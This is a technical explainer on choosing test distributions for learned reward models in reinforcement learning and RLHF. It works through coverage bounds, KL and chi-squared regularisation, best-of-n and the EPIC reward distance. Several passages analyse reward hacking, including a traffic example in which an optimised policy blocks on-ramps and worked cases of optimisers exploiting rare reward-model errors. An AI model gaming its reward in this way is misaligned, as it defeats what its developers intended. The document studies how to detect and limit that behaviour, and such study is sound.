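# Choosing the state distribution for evaluating a learned reward

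## What it means to test a learned reward, and on which states

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model, by scoring its behaviour with a reward function and adjusting the agent so that its later behaviour scores higher. A programmer can write a reward function for chess in a few lines. Nobody knows how to write one for polite driving or sound medical advice, so engineers fit a function to human data and train the agent with this *learned reward*. The *true reward* is the function that would express what people want from the agent, and nobody has it written down outside artificial tests.

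A learned reward is fitted to finite data, so it is accurate on some inputs and wrong on others, and the result of any test depends on which inputs are used. An engineer can test it on held-out data, situations an expert reaches, situations the agent reaches before or after training, or a broad random sample. The same reward can pass on one of these sets and fail on another. Training pushes the agent toward situations that the reward scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake, which may be situations where nobody collected data.

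### States, policies and occupancy

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces with a thermostat. The *state* is the room's temperature, say 65°F, and the *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that picks the action, such as "heater on below 70". A *transition* is a triple (s, a, s′) of state, action and next state, such as (65°F, heater on, 66°F). The physics of the room determines how likely each next state is, given the current state and action.

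A *rollout* is a recorded run of a policy. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γᵗ, where t is the step number, counted from 0, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a rollout in which the room is too cold for two steps and on target for the next two has a return of 0 + 0 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539. The value of a policy π under a reward R, written J_R(π), is its average return.

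The same value has a second form that is more useful for testing. The *occupancy measure* d_π(s, a, s′) adds up, over all time steps, γᵗ times the probability that the policy makes that transition at step t. It records how often the policy visits each transition, with later visits discounted. The value is then a weighted sum of rewards, and so is the error that a learned reward R̂ makes about a policy:

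J_R̂(π) − J_R(π) = Σ d_π(s, a, s′) · [R̂(s, a, s′) − R(s, a, s′)]

The effect of an error in a learned reward depends on how often the policy visits the states where the error occurs. If a thermostat's learned reward is wrong at 95°F, the mistake does no harm under a policy that never lets the room get that hot, but it accounts for nearly all of the reward error under a policy that holds the room at that temperature. Optimisation changes how often the policy visits each state, so bounds on the true reward lost through training all need some assumption about which states the optimised policy visits.

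Language models fit a simpler version of this scheme, in which the prompt is the state and the complete response is the action. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the common simplification to a "contextual bandit", in which prompts arrive independently from a fixed distribution and no state follows the response. Each rollout is one prompt and one response, usually without discounting. Optimisation therefore changes only the responses, not which prompts appear, so for a single-turn chatbot, choosing the states on which to test a learned reward becomes a matter of choosing whose responses to test it on.

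That convenience does not extend to agents. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for multi-turn agents, distinguishes two ways of dividing the text into states and actions. At the level of tokens (the word fragments a model produces one by one), the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the two joined. At the level of whole turns, a single-turn task is a bandit, but a multi-turn task is a full decision process with real transitions, because each action changes what the environment returns. For example, a coding agent that deletes a file enters a state that the original prompts did not contain.

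### How people fit a reward, and what the data leave open

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations as its data and looks for a reward under which an observed expert's behaviour makes sense. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified degeneracy as its central difficulty, meaning that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. One of these is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Many later methods assume a demonstrator who errs in a known way, for example a "Boltzmann-rational" one, whose probability of taking an action rises exponentially with how good the action is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that if that model of the demonstrator is right, the learned reward must put all policies in the same order as the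 true one. However, people seldom err in exactly the assumed way.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how far each kind of data determines the reward when the supply is infinite. Even unlimited trajectories from an optimal expert leave the reward effectively unconstrained in states the expert never visits. The only restriction is that leaving the visited states must not yield a higher return than the expert's behaviour.

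The other common source is comparisons. A person sees two clips of behaviour, or two responses to one prompt, and picks the better. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback: asked who the South African president is, one model named Jacob Zuma and another named Cyril Ramaphosa with a note that positions change, and the annotator preferred the longer answer. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns scores into choice probabilities:

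P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A gap of 1 between the scores means a 73% chance that the annotator picks the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Fitting chooses the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Only the difference r₁ − r₂ enters the formula, so adding a constant to every score leaves the probability of each recorded choice unchanged, as Liu and colleagues point out. The constant can also differ between prompts, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore does not establish that the first response is better.

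### Four meanings of "correct"

The most literal standard requires the learned reward R̂ to equal the true reward R on every transition. This is far too strict, and a test that measures how far R̂ is from R can reject a good reward or accept a bad one. Suppose the true reward is 1 for one destination and 0 for another. A learned reward of 100 and 0 is off by 99, yet it ranks every policy correctly. If the true rewards are instead 0.01 and 0 and the learned ones are −0.01 and 0, the largest error is only 0.02, but the ranking is reversed. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that multiplying a reward by a positive constant can move it arbitrarily far while preserving its ordering of policies, and that two rewards can be arbitrarily close while ordering all policies in opposite ways.

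Rescaling is easy to spot. Potential shaping is harder. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. Along a rollout that begins in s₀ the additions cancel in pairs:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

With γ below 1, a bounded Φ and a long enough run, the first term on the right vanishes, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, not on the policy. Suppose γ = 0.9, and Φ is 50 in one doorway and 0 elsewhere. Shaping then adds 45 to the reward for entering the doorway and subtracts 50 from the reward for leaving it a step later. Discounted to the moment of entry, that 50 is worth 45, so the two changes cancel. A tester who compares rewards transition by transition finds errors of 45 and 50, even though the ranking of policies is unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy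 Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping and positive rescaling preserve the best policy, and that no other change is guaranteed to do so without more knowledge of the environment.

The second meaning is that R̂ must order *all policies* as R does. In one known environment, this allows slightly more freedom than shaping and scaling. Reward can also move among the possible outcomes of an action if the average stays the same, a change called S′-redistribution. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal chance, rewards of 4 and 0 are equivalent to 2 and 2. The STARC paper cites a proof that these three changes, and no others, preserve the ordering. But if the odds change to nine to one in favor of the first state, the averages become 3.6 and 2, so the rewards are no longer equivalent. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that if the data don't rule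 out S′-redistribution, the learned reward can have any average value wherever the new environment's transition odds differ from the old.

A third standard requires only that the two rewards have the same *best* policy. That would be enough if training always found the best policy, but it often stops at a decent one, so the order among decent policies matters too. Even when two rewards rank all policies the same way, training on them can produce different results. Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress that the practical effect of reward shaping depends on the agent's initial estimates of how much return each action will bring, so two theoretically equivalent rewards can differ in how fast an agent learns from them.

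The weakest meaning, and the one most tests check, is that training on R̂ yields a good policy *in this one environment*. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows how limited this is with two rewards on a three-by-three grid, called Path and Cliff. When every move goes where the agent intends, both rewards have the same best policy, so the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal that they differ. When the floor is slippery, the best policy under Cliff takes the top row and accepts a penalty of 1, because the middle row now carries a risk of falling into a square with a penalty of 4.

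### Where the test transitions can come from

Five sources of transitions recur in the literature. They differ in what they cost and, more awkwardly, in when they exist.

| Source | Earliest time it exists | Who supplies the true labels | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data | Before the reward is fitted | Whoever labelled the training data | Labels lost to training |
| Expert rollouts | Once someone competent has done the task | The expert, implicitly; a labeller for anything finer than "this was good" | Skilled time |
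| Starting policy's rollouts | Before the reward is fitted | New labellers, or the training labellers if the data came from this policy | Labels; sampling is cheap |
| Optimised policy's rollouts | After training against the learned reward | New labellers for each new policy | A training run, then labels |
| Broad or random coverage | Any time, given a simulator | The true reward function, in artificial tests | Labels spent on transitions that no sensible policy makes |

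In simulated control experiments, labels are almost free because the experimenter wrote the true reward and can query it millions of times. With language models, somebody has to read the responses. Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per comparison, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, gives a lower range of $0.10 to $0.70 for annotations that took between ten seconds and five minutes each. An AI judge is far cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents per pair, including the cost of generating the conversation. At those rates, a new test set of 5,000 comparisons costs $6,500 with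 human labels at $1.30 each, and $50 to $100 with an AI judge.

AI labels are a stand-in for the true reward, and so, to a degree, are human labels. Banerjee and colleagues had two people and an AI judge label the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. On helpfulness, the people agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66% of the time. The sample is tiny and both annotators co-wrote the paper, but the results give a rough sense of how noisy the labels are. A reward model that matches three quarters of such labels may be scoring close to the best possible. If the AI judge and the reward model share a bias, such as favoring long answers, testing one against the other will not reveal it.

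Held-out data are the default because they require no collection beyond the training set, but this also means they leave out the same kinds of states. In preference datasets the responses often come from a mixture of models, as in the PRISM example, so held-out data can differ considerably from the starting policy's own responses. The two are nearly the same when developers collect comparisons on the starting policy's outputs. Expert rollouts are narrower still because they show only what goes right. A reward can score them perfectly and still give absurd values to everything an expert would avoid.

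A broad-coverage distribution is meant to avoid depending on any one competent policy. In a simulator, it can consist of uniformly drawn transitions, rollouts of a random policy, or a mixture of random and expert behaviour. Direct reward distances such as EPIC also need such a distribution. Drawing states and next states independently produces physically impossible transitions, while a random policy may never get past the first obstacle. The problem is worse for text, because random tokens are gibberish and how a reward model scores gibberish matters little. The nearest practical substitute is a pool of responses from many different models.

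The optimised policy's rollouts are the responses it will produce in use, but they do not exist until somebody has trained a policy on the reward. They are also specific to one training run. If the developer refits the reward, optimises for longer, or relaxes the penalty that holds the policy near its starting point, the responses change, and the labels bought for the previous policy describe a distribution the policy no longer produces. A developer can learn from these rollouts that a reward has failed, but cannot learn it before using the reward unless they are willing to treat a full training run as part of the test.

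### The rollout method

The traditional approach treats the training run as part of the test. In what Gleave and colleagues call the *rollout method*, evaluators train a policy on the learned reward, record its rollouts, and judge the behaviour by eye or by its return under the true reward. The method is slow. In a toy task where a point moves along a line, they estimate that training policies for five rewards, three times each, takes 14,745 seconds (about four hours), while comparing the reward functions directly takes 17 seconds.

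Its results can also be wrong in two ways. A *false negative* is a good reward that fails the test because the training algorithm failed to optimise it. A *false positive* is a bad reward that happens to produce good behaviour in the test environment. Gleave and colleagues illustrate a false positive with three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C, the worst of the three.

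A numerical example shows which tests could have caught this. Suppose the agent starts at a junction, moves to one of the three states and stays there, collecting that state's reward at every step. With γ = 0.9, the return is ten times the reward per step. The true rewards are 10 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C, and the learned rewards are 10 for A, 0 for B and 8 for C. The trained policy goes to A and earns a true return of 100, the maximum, so its regret (the true return lost by using it instead of the best available policy) is zero. If the way to A is blocked, the return under the learned reward is 80 at C and 0 at B, so the agent goes to C and earns a true return of 0, where B would have given 80.

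Before the change, the expert's rollouts and the optimised policy's rollouts contain only A, where the learned reward is exactly right. A random policy visits all three states and reveals an average error of (0 + 8 + 8)/3, or about 5.3 per state. Held-out comparisons may or may not reveal the error, depending on how many pairs compare B with C. If only one pair in twenty does, the reward orders 95% of pairs correctly and gets every comparison of B with C wrong.

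It is tempting to think that the rollout method and a check of the reward's accuracy *on those same rollouts* amount to one test. They answer different questions. The first asks how much true return the policy earned, and the second asks whether R̂ agrees with R on the transitions the policy made. The same three states, with the true rewards unchanged and A reachable, separate them:

| Learned reward for A, B, C | Where the policy settles | True return | Error per step on its own rollouts |
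|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 8 | A | 100 | 0 |
| 10, 8, 12 | C | 0 | 12 |
| 10, 8, 0, but training gets stuck | B | 80 | 0 |
| 4, 8, 0 | B | 80 | 0 |

In the second row, the learned reward is too high at C, the policy goes there, and both tests detect the error. People who worry about optimisation usually have this case in mind, and sampling from the optimised policy is very good at finding it.

The last two rows are harder to diagnose. In one, the reward is perfect and the training algorithm is at fault. In the other, the training worked but the reward undervalues A. Both policies sit in B with a return of 80, and both rewards are exactly right about B, so a developer can't use the return or the accuracy check to work out which part to repair. A developer can distinguish the two cases by using the learned reward to score an expert's visit to A, which neither policy makes. The perfect reward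 gives that visit 100, more than the 80 it gives the trained policy, so the training missed a better option. The faulty reward gives it only 40, so the trained policy still scores higher than the expert.

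## How error on one distribution becomes loss under another

In the junction examples, policies lost true return in three ways: the learned reward scored C too high, it scored A too low, or training got stuck. A line of algebra turns these causes into an exact account of regret. Write π* for the truly best policy and π̂ for the optimised one, then add and subtract each policy's value under the learned reward R̂:

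J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) = [J_R(π*) − J_R̂(π*)] + [J_R̂(π*) − J_R̂(π̂)] + [J_R̂(π̂) − J_R(π̂)]

The left-hand side is the regret. The opening bracket is the amount by which R̂ undervalues the best policy, and the closing bracket is the amount by which it overvalues the optimised policy. The middle bracket compares the two policies under R̂ itself. If training succeeded, π̂ scores at least as well under R̂ as any other policy, so the middle bracket is zero or negative, and dropping it leaves the central inequality:

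regret ≤ (undervaluation of π*) + (overvaluation of π̂)

Here is the account for the junction, where the true returns are 100 for A, 80 for B and 0 for C:

| Learned reward for A, B, C | Policy settles at | Undervaluation of best policy | Middle bracket | Overvaluation of optimised policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 12 | C | 0 | −20 | 120 | 100 |
| 4, 8, 0 | B | 60 | −40 | 0 | 20 |
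| 10, 8, 0, but training gets stuck | B | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Each error term is a sum over the transitions that one policy makes. Rollouts of a near-optimal expert therefore test only for undervaluation, and rollouts of the optimised policy test only for overvaluation.

Overvaluation is the harder term to control. Errors along the best policy's path tend to average out because that policy doesn't depend on the learned reward, whereas the optimised policy is chosen for scoring well on it. Suppose a thousand responses are equally good and the learned reward adds independent noise to each. The average error is close to zero, but the optimiser picks the top-scoring response, whose score is almost certainly an overestimate.

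Neither term means much in isolation, because adding a constant to every score of a reward model, or applying potential shaping, raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount. Anyone who measures error on only one set of rollouts has to fix the zero point first. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using the error in the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt, where the constants cancel.

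### Coverage

Before training, a developer has neither the best policy's rollouts nor the optimised policy's. They have some test distribution μ and the mean absolute error on it, ε = Σ μ·|R̂ − R|. Multiplying and dividing by μ connects this error to the value of any policy π:

|J_R̂(π) − J_R(π)| ≤ Σ d_π·|R̂ − R| = Σ μ·(d_π/μ)·|R̂ − R| ≤ C_π·ε

C_π is the *coverage coefficient*, the largest value of d_π/μ over all transitions. Applying the bound to both policies gives

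regret ≤ (C_π* + C_π̂)·ε

Suppose one thermostat reading in a thousand in the test data is above 90°F, and the optimised policy spends half its time above that temperature. The coefficient is then at least 500, so a mean test error of 0.01 is compatible with an overvaluation of 5 per step. If the test data contain no such readings, the coefficient is infinite and the bound places no limit on the overvaluation. The regret bound for EPIC, a distance between reward functions, also multiplies an error by a coverage ratio.

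The coefficient for π* concerns one fixed policy, but π̂ isn't known before training, so a guarantee made in advance has to cover every policy that training might produce. The literature calls coverage *concentrability*, and *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) gives the two usual definitions. All-policy coverage takes the largest ratio over a whole class of policies, while single-policy coverage takes it for the best policy alone. Much of the theory is an attempt to prove guarantees that require only single-policy coverage.

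### How far an optimiser can move the policy

For a language model answering single prompts, d_π is the probability of a response under the policy π. If the test responses come from the starting policy, C_π̂ is the largest factor by which optimisation raises the probability of any response, so it depends on the optimiser.

Best-of-n can return a response only if that response is among the n draws. The chance of drawing it at least once in n tries is at most n times the chance of drawing it in a single try, so C_π̂ ≤ n.

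Training with a KL penalty maximises the average learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. The exact optimum has a closed form:

π̂(y) = π₀(y)·exp(R̂(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(R̂/β) under π₀. Z is at least exp(lowest reward/β), so no response can gain more than a factor of exp(reward range/β). For a range of 1 and β = 0.05, this is exp(20), or about 4.9 × 10⁸. PPO only approximates this optimum, so how it compares with best-of-n in practice is a matter for measurement.

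Suppose a reward model is wrong about only one type of response, which has probability 1 in 10,000 under the starting policy, a learned reward of 1 and a true reward of −1. Every other response has a learned and true reward of 0. The mean absolute test error is 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002, so the model looks very accurate.

| Optimiser | Limit on the ratio | Bound on overvaluation | Share of bad responses | Actual overvaluation |
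|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 0.0032 | 0.16% | 0.0032 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 148 | 0.030 | 1.5% | 0.029 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 22,026 | 4.4 | 69% | 1.4 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 97,000 | over 99.99% | 2.0 |

The same reward model, with the same test score, does almost no harm under best-of-16 but severe harm under a weak KL penalty. Best-of-n would need about 11,600 draws per prompt to match the policy at β = 0.1.

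The jump between β = 0.2 and β = 0.1 comes from the KL penalty on rare responses. A policy that gives the bad response every time has a KL divergence of ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2 from the starting policy. At β = 0.2 the penalty is 1.84, more than the learned reward of 1 that the policy gains. The penalty falls below that reward at β = 0.1, where it is 0.92, and at β = 0.05, where it is 0.46. The two are equal near β = 0.11. In this example, even a small reduction in β from 0.12 to 0.10 raises the share of bad responses from 29% to 69%.

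Testing on the starting policy's responses is a poor way to find this fault. A set of 5,000 comparisons contains 10,000 responses, and there is a 37% chance that none of them is the bad type. If one appears, it probably produces a single wrong comparison, which would not stand out from ordinary disagreement between annotators. Expert rollouts contain no bad responses. Twenty responses from the policy trained at β = 0.1 would contain about fourteen bad ones.

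### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Theoretical work on offline preference learning studies how many comparisons are enough when no more can be collected. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known, bounded features. They show that maximum-likelihood estimation from n comparisons recovers the weights with an error of order √(d/n), but only in the directions in which the compared responses differ. If the two responses in every pair are equally polite, the data give no information about the weight on politeness.

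Good estimates of this kind do not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however large n is. In the same problem, a *pessimistic* policy loses at most a constant divided by √n. The pessimistic method keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data, scores each policy by the least favourable of them, and picks the policy with the best score. An action that the data barely constrain has a bad worst case, so the method avoids it. In terms of the two-term inequality, pessimism suppresses overvaluation, so the data need to cover only the best policy.

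Exact pessimism is hard to compute for a neural network, so practitioners use a KL penalty instead. Song and colleagues study how well this substitute works, assuming Bradley–Terry preferences, a learned reward with a small mean squared error on the starting policy's responses, and a cap R′ on the absolute size of the learned reward, which developers can enforce by clipping. The trained policy then stays within a KL divergence of 2R′/β from the starting policy, and the loss is at most of order C·√(mean squared error), where C measures coverage only for policies inside that KL radius. Song and colleagues call this local coverage, whereas global coverage would require the starting policy to give every possible response a reasonable probability.

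Local coverage is an improvement, but C can still be huge, as Song and colleagues point out. A KL limit bounds the *average* log-ratio, so it constrains the ratio very loosely for responses that the policy gives only sometimes. With the 9.2 units of KL from the example, a policy could produce one response 10% of the time even though the starting policy gives it a probability around 10⁴⁰ times smaller.

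The problem is worse for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons. Song and colleagues use a case with three responses, of which the starting policy produces only two. Suppose it produces each of these half the time. DPO may cut both to 45% and put the remaining 10% on the third response, which can be arbitrarily bad. With β = 0.1, the reward implied by the new policy has moved by only 0.01 on each of the first two responses, and the difference between them hasn't changed, so the shift can't be detected by comparing them. When Song and colleagues added a KL penalty computed on the policy's own unlabelled samples, a 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation model's win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%.

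Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the choice of penalty is the weak point. They replace the KL penalty with a mixture of KL and χ² divergence. The χ² divergence grows with the ratio π̂/π₀, whereas KL grows only with its logarithm. With the mixture, the largest ratio at the optimum falls from exp(reward range/β) to roughly 1 + (reward range/β). For a range of 1 and β = 0.05, that is a drop from 4.9 × 10⁸ to about 21. In the 1-in-10,000 example, a pure χ² penalty of that strength lets the bad type reach 0.21% of responses, compared with over 99.99% under the KL penalty. The same limit prevents a rare response that really is excellent from gaining more than a factor of 21.

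Their guarantee needs only single-policy coverage, but it assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a policy class that contains the regularised optimum. Its constant also grows exponentially with the reward range, because large reward gaps produce nearly identical comparison results. When one response's reward is higher by 5, annotators pick it 99.3% of the time, and when it is higher by 6, they pick it 99.8% of the time, so telling the two gaps apart takes a lot of labels.

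### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

All of these results require the learned reward to be numerically close to the true one on the test data. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires only that the two be correlated. It defines an *r-correlated proxy* as a reward whose correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a chosen reference policy visits. *Reward hacking* then means that a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In one example, a traffic simulator, the true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving, but the optimised policy makes its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves fast while everyone on the ramp waits indefinitely.

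This definition changes the benchmark from the best policy to the reference policy, which removes the need to cover the best policy. Write G for a policy's gain over the reference policy in true reward, Ĝ for its gain in the proxy, and σ and σ̂ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G/σ ≥ (1/r)·[Ĝ/σ̂ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

where χ² is the average, under the new policy, of its occupancy ratio to the reference policy minus 1. The theorem assumes that the new policy never visits anything the reference policy never visits.

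In the 1-in-10,000 example, the correlation is −1 because the only responses that differ from the rest move the two rewards in opposite directions, so the faulty reward doesn't meet the definition of a proxy. If the ordinary responses instead vary, with half worth 0.5 and half worth −0.5 under both rewards, the correlation becomes 0.9992, although the fault is unchanged. A policy that always picks from the better half has a χ² of about 1, and the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.96 standard deviations (the actual gain is 1.00). χ² rises to 9,999 for a policy that always gives the bad response, and the guarantee and the actual result are both −2.0. Since the correlation is the same for both policies, reporting it without the χ² term gives very little information about the outcome.

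For agents, the ratio has to compare occupancy measures, not just action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated diabetes patient and a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can yield a general guarantee like the one above. In the experiment, the reference policy scored −72.6 (in thousands), unrestricted optimisation −599.0, a KL penalty on actions −73.4, and a χ² penalty on state-action occupancy −47.6. Each penalty's strength was chosen using the true reward, so a developer without access to it should expect worse results. In single-turn chat, penalising action distributions is equivalent to penalising occupancy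 measures.

### Newer results, and what they measure

Work from 2025 and 2026 has sharpened the bounds and made it clearer that they depend on the definition of loss. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study what any method of choosing among sampled responses to a fixed prompt could achieve, given a known mean squared error under the starting policy. For every method, some pair of true and learned rewards consistent with that error makes it lose at least ¼·√(C × mean squared error) relative to a policy with coverage C. Here C is the average ratio, which is never larger than the maximum. The 1-in-10,000 example has a mean squared error of 0.0004, so against a comparison policy with C = 10,000 the lower bound on this worst-case loss is 0.5. Better sampling can't remove this loss, because the reward model may fail to recognise an excellent but rare response.

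They also show that the worst-case loss of best-of-n contains a term that grows as √(n × mean squared error), so enough draws will do harm in some problems. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics, taking 8,192 draws from the small language model Phi-3-Mini lowered accuracy by 5.6% with the weakest of four reward models and raised it by 12% to 13% with the two strongest. The square root of 8,192 is about 90, so the reward model's typical error could grow about ninetyfold under the theory, but nothing like that happened with the better reward models.

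In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) question the use of squared error to measure a reward model, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which responses best-of-n picks. They instead measure the reward model by how often it misorders two responses from the starting policy, and the outcome by win rate against that policy. On these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Too large an n still leads to reward hacking. To prevent this, they propose drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top N/M by learned reward, which keeps the ratio below M however large N becomes. With M = 16, the bad type in the example stays at about 0.16% even for a million draws, whereas ordinary best-of-n would return it almost every time.

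The optimality result depends heavily on the use of win rate. A catastrophic response counts as one lost comparison, the same as a response only slightly worse than its competitor, so a rare disaster barely lowers the win rate. Ignoring the severity of a loss seems reasonable when choosing between chatbots on style, but much less so for an agent with access to a payment system.

A similar difference in how loss is measured explains an apparent contradiction with Zhu and colleagues. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a developer can use the fitted reward as it is, without pessimism, and still need only single-policy coverage. The number of comparisons grows as 1/(target loss), not as its square. But loss here is measured in true reward *minus the KL penalty*, and the optimal policy for that objective always stays within a factor of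 exp(1/β) of the starting policy when rewards lie between 0 and 1. When new comparisons arrive during training, exp(1/β) also multiplies the total loss in the paper's result. If loss is measured in true reward alone, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) notes that the required data still grow at least as 1/(target loss)².

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes single-policy coverage as both necessary and sufficient for the penalised objective. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the loss under this objective equals β times the KL divergence from the trained policy to the ideal penalised one. In the example at β = 0.05, the ideal policy gives the bad response with probability of about 10⁻⁴ × e⁻²⁰, so a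 policy that always gives it has a loss of 0.05 × (9.2 + 20) ≈ 1.46. The faster rates do not make this reward model safe to optimise at that β.

### Why the bounds can be far too pessimistic

At β = 0.05, the coverage bound in the example allowed an overvaluation of 97,000, although rewards run from −1 to 1 and the actual overvaluation was 2. The bound is this loose partly because exp(reward range/β) doesn't account for probabilities being capped at 1. A response that starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can become at most 10,000 times more likely. Long responses also inflate the probability ratio, because ratios multiply across tokens. If training makes each token of a 200-token answer 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 190 million times more likely, even though a reader might see nothing unusual in it.

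The bound also assumes that the largest errors occur where the ratio is largest. The example was constructed that way, but with a real reward model, many of the responses that gain the most probability are good ones that the model scores correctly. Taking absolute values also keeps errors from cancelling, so even a harmless constant shift counts as error. Huang, Block and colleagues warn that squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative.

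The most important thing a coverage ratio omits is generalisation. It treats responses as unrelated, so a response missing from the test data could have any reward, but reward models do relate responses to one another. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The first differs from the second exactly as the second differs from the third. If the true reward is linear in these features, comparing only the second and third responses is enough to learn how much better or worse the first is, even though its coverage coefficient is infinite. This is why Zhu and colleagues state their bound in terms of features instead of individual responses. The bound holds only if the features capture everything that matters to the true reward. If the first response exploits the reward model, the features probably miss something that matters about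 it, and comparing the other two would not reveal this.

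## Reward distances: EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD

Coverage bounds count a constant added to every reward, or potential shaping, as an error, although neither changes which policy is best. A *reward distance* removes such harmless differences and then compares what is left of the two reward functions, without training a policy. The result is a single number that is zero for equivalent rewards. Because two different reward functions can be at distance zero, the distance is a *pseudometric*. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two rewards is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

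### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which has two steps. The tester picks a state distribution D_S and an action distribution D_A, draws two states S and S′ independently from D_S and an action A from D_A, and rewrites each reward as

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

This operation, called *canonicalisation*, adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, then subtracts the average reward for leaving s and the discounted average reward over all transitions. If the reward has been shaped with a potential Φ, the average for s contributes +Φ(s), which cancels the −Φ(s) in the reward, and the average for s′ contributes −γΦ(s′), which cancels the γΦ(s′). The remaining terms are averages of Φ over S and S′, which cancel because both states are drawn from D_S.

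The other step draws transitions from a coverage distribution, computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards, and turns it into the *Pearson distance*:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the distance. The square root stretches the scale near zero, so a correlation of 0.99 still gives a distance of 0.07.

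In an example world with two states, the agent can stay or move. The reward is 1 for moving from state 1 to state 2 and 0 otherwise, γ is 0.9, and all distributions are uniform. A second reward adds potential shaping to the first, with a potential of 0 in state 1 and 5 in state 2.

| | 1→1 | 1→2 | 2→1 | 2→2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 5.5 | −5 | −0.5 |
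| Canonical form of either | −0.275 | 0.275 | 0.225 | −0.225 |

For the move 1→2, the original reward averages 0.5 for leaving state 1, 0 for leaving state 2 and 0.25 overall, so its canonical value is 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.225 = 0.275. The same averages for the shaped reward are 2.75, −2.75 and 0, so its canonical value is also 5.5 − 2.475 − 2.75 − 0 = 0.275. Canonicalisation reduces the Pearson distance between the two rewards from 0.27 to zero.

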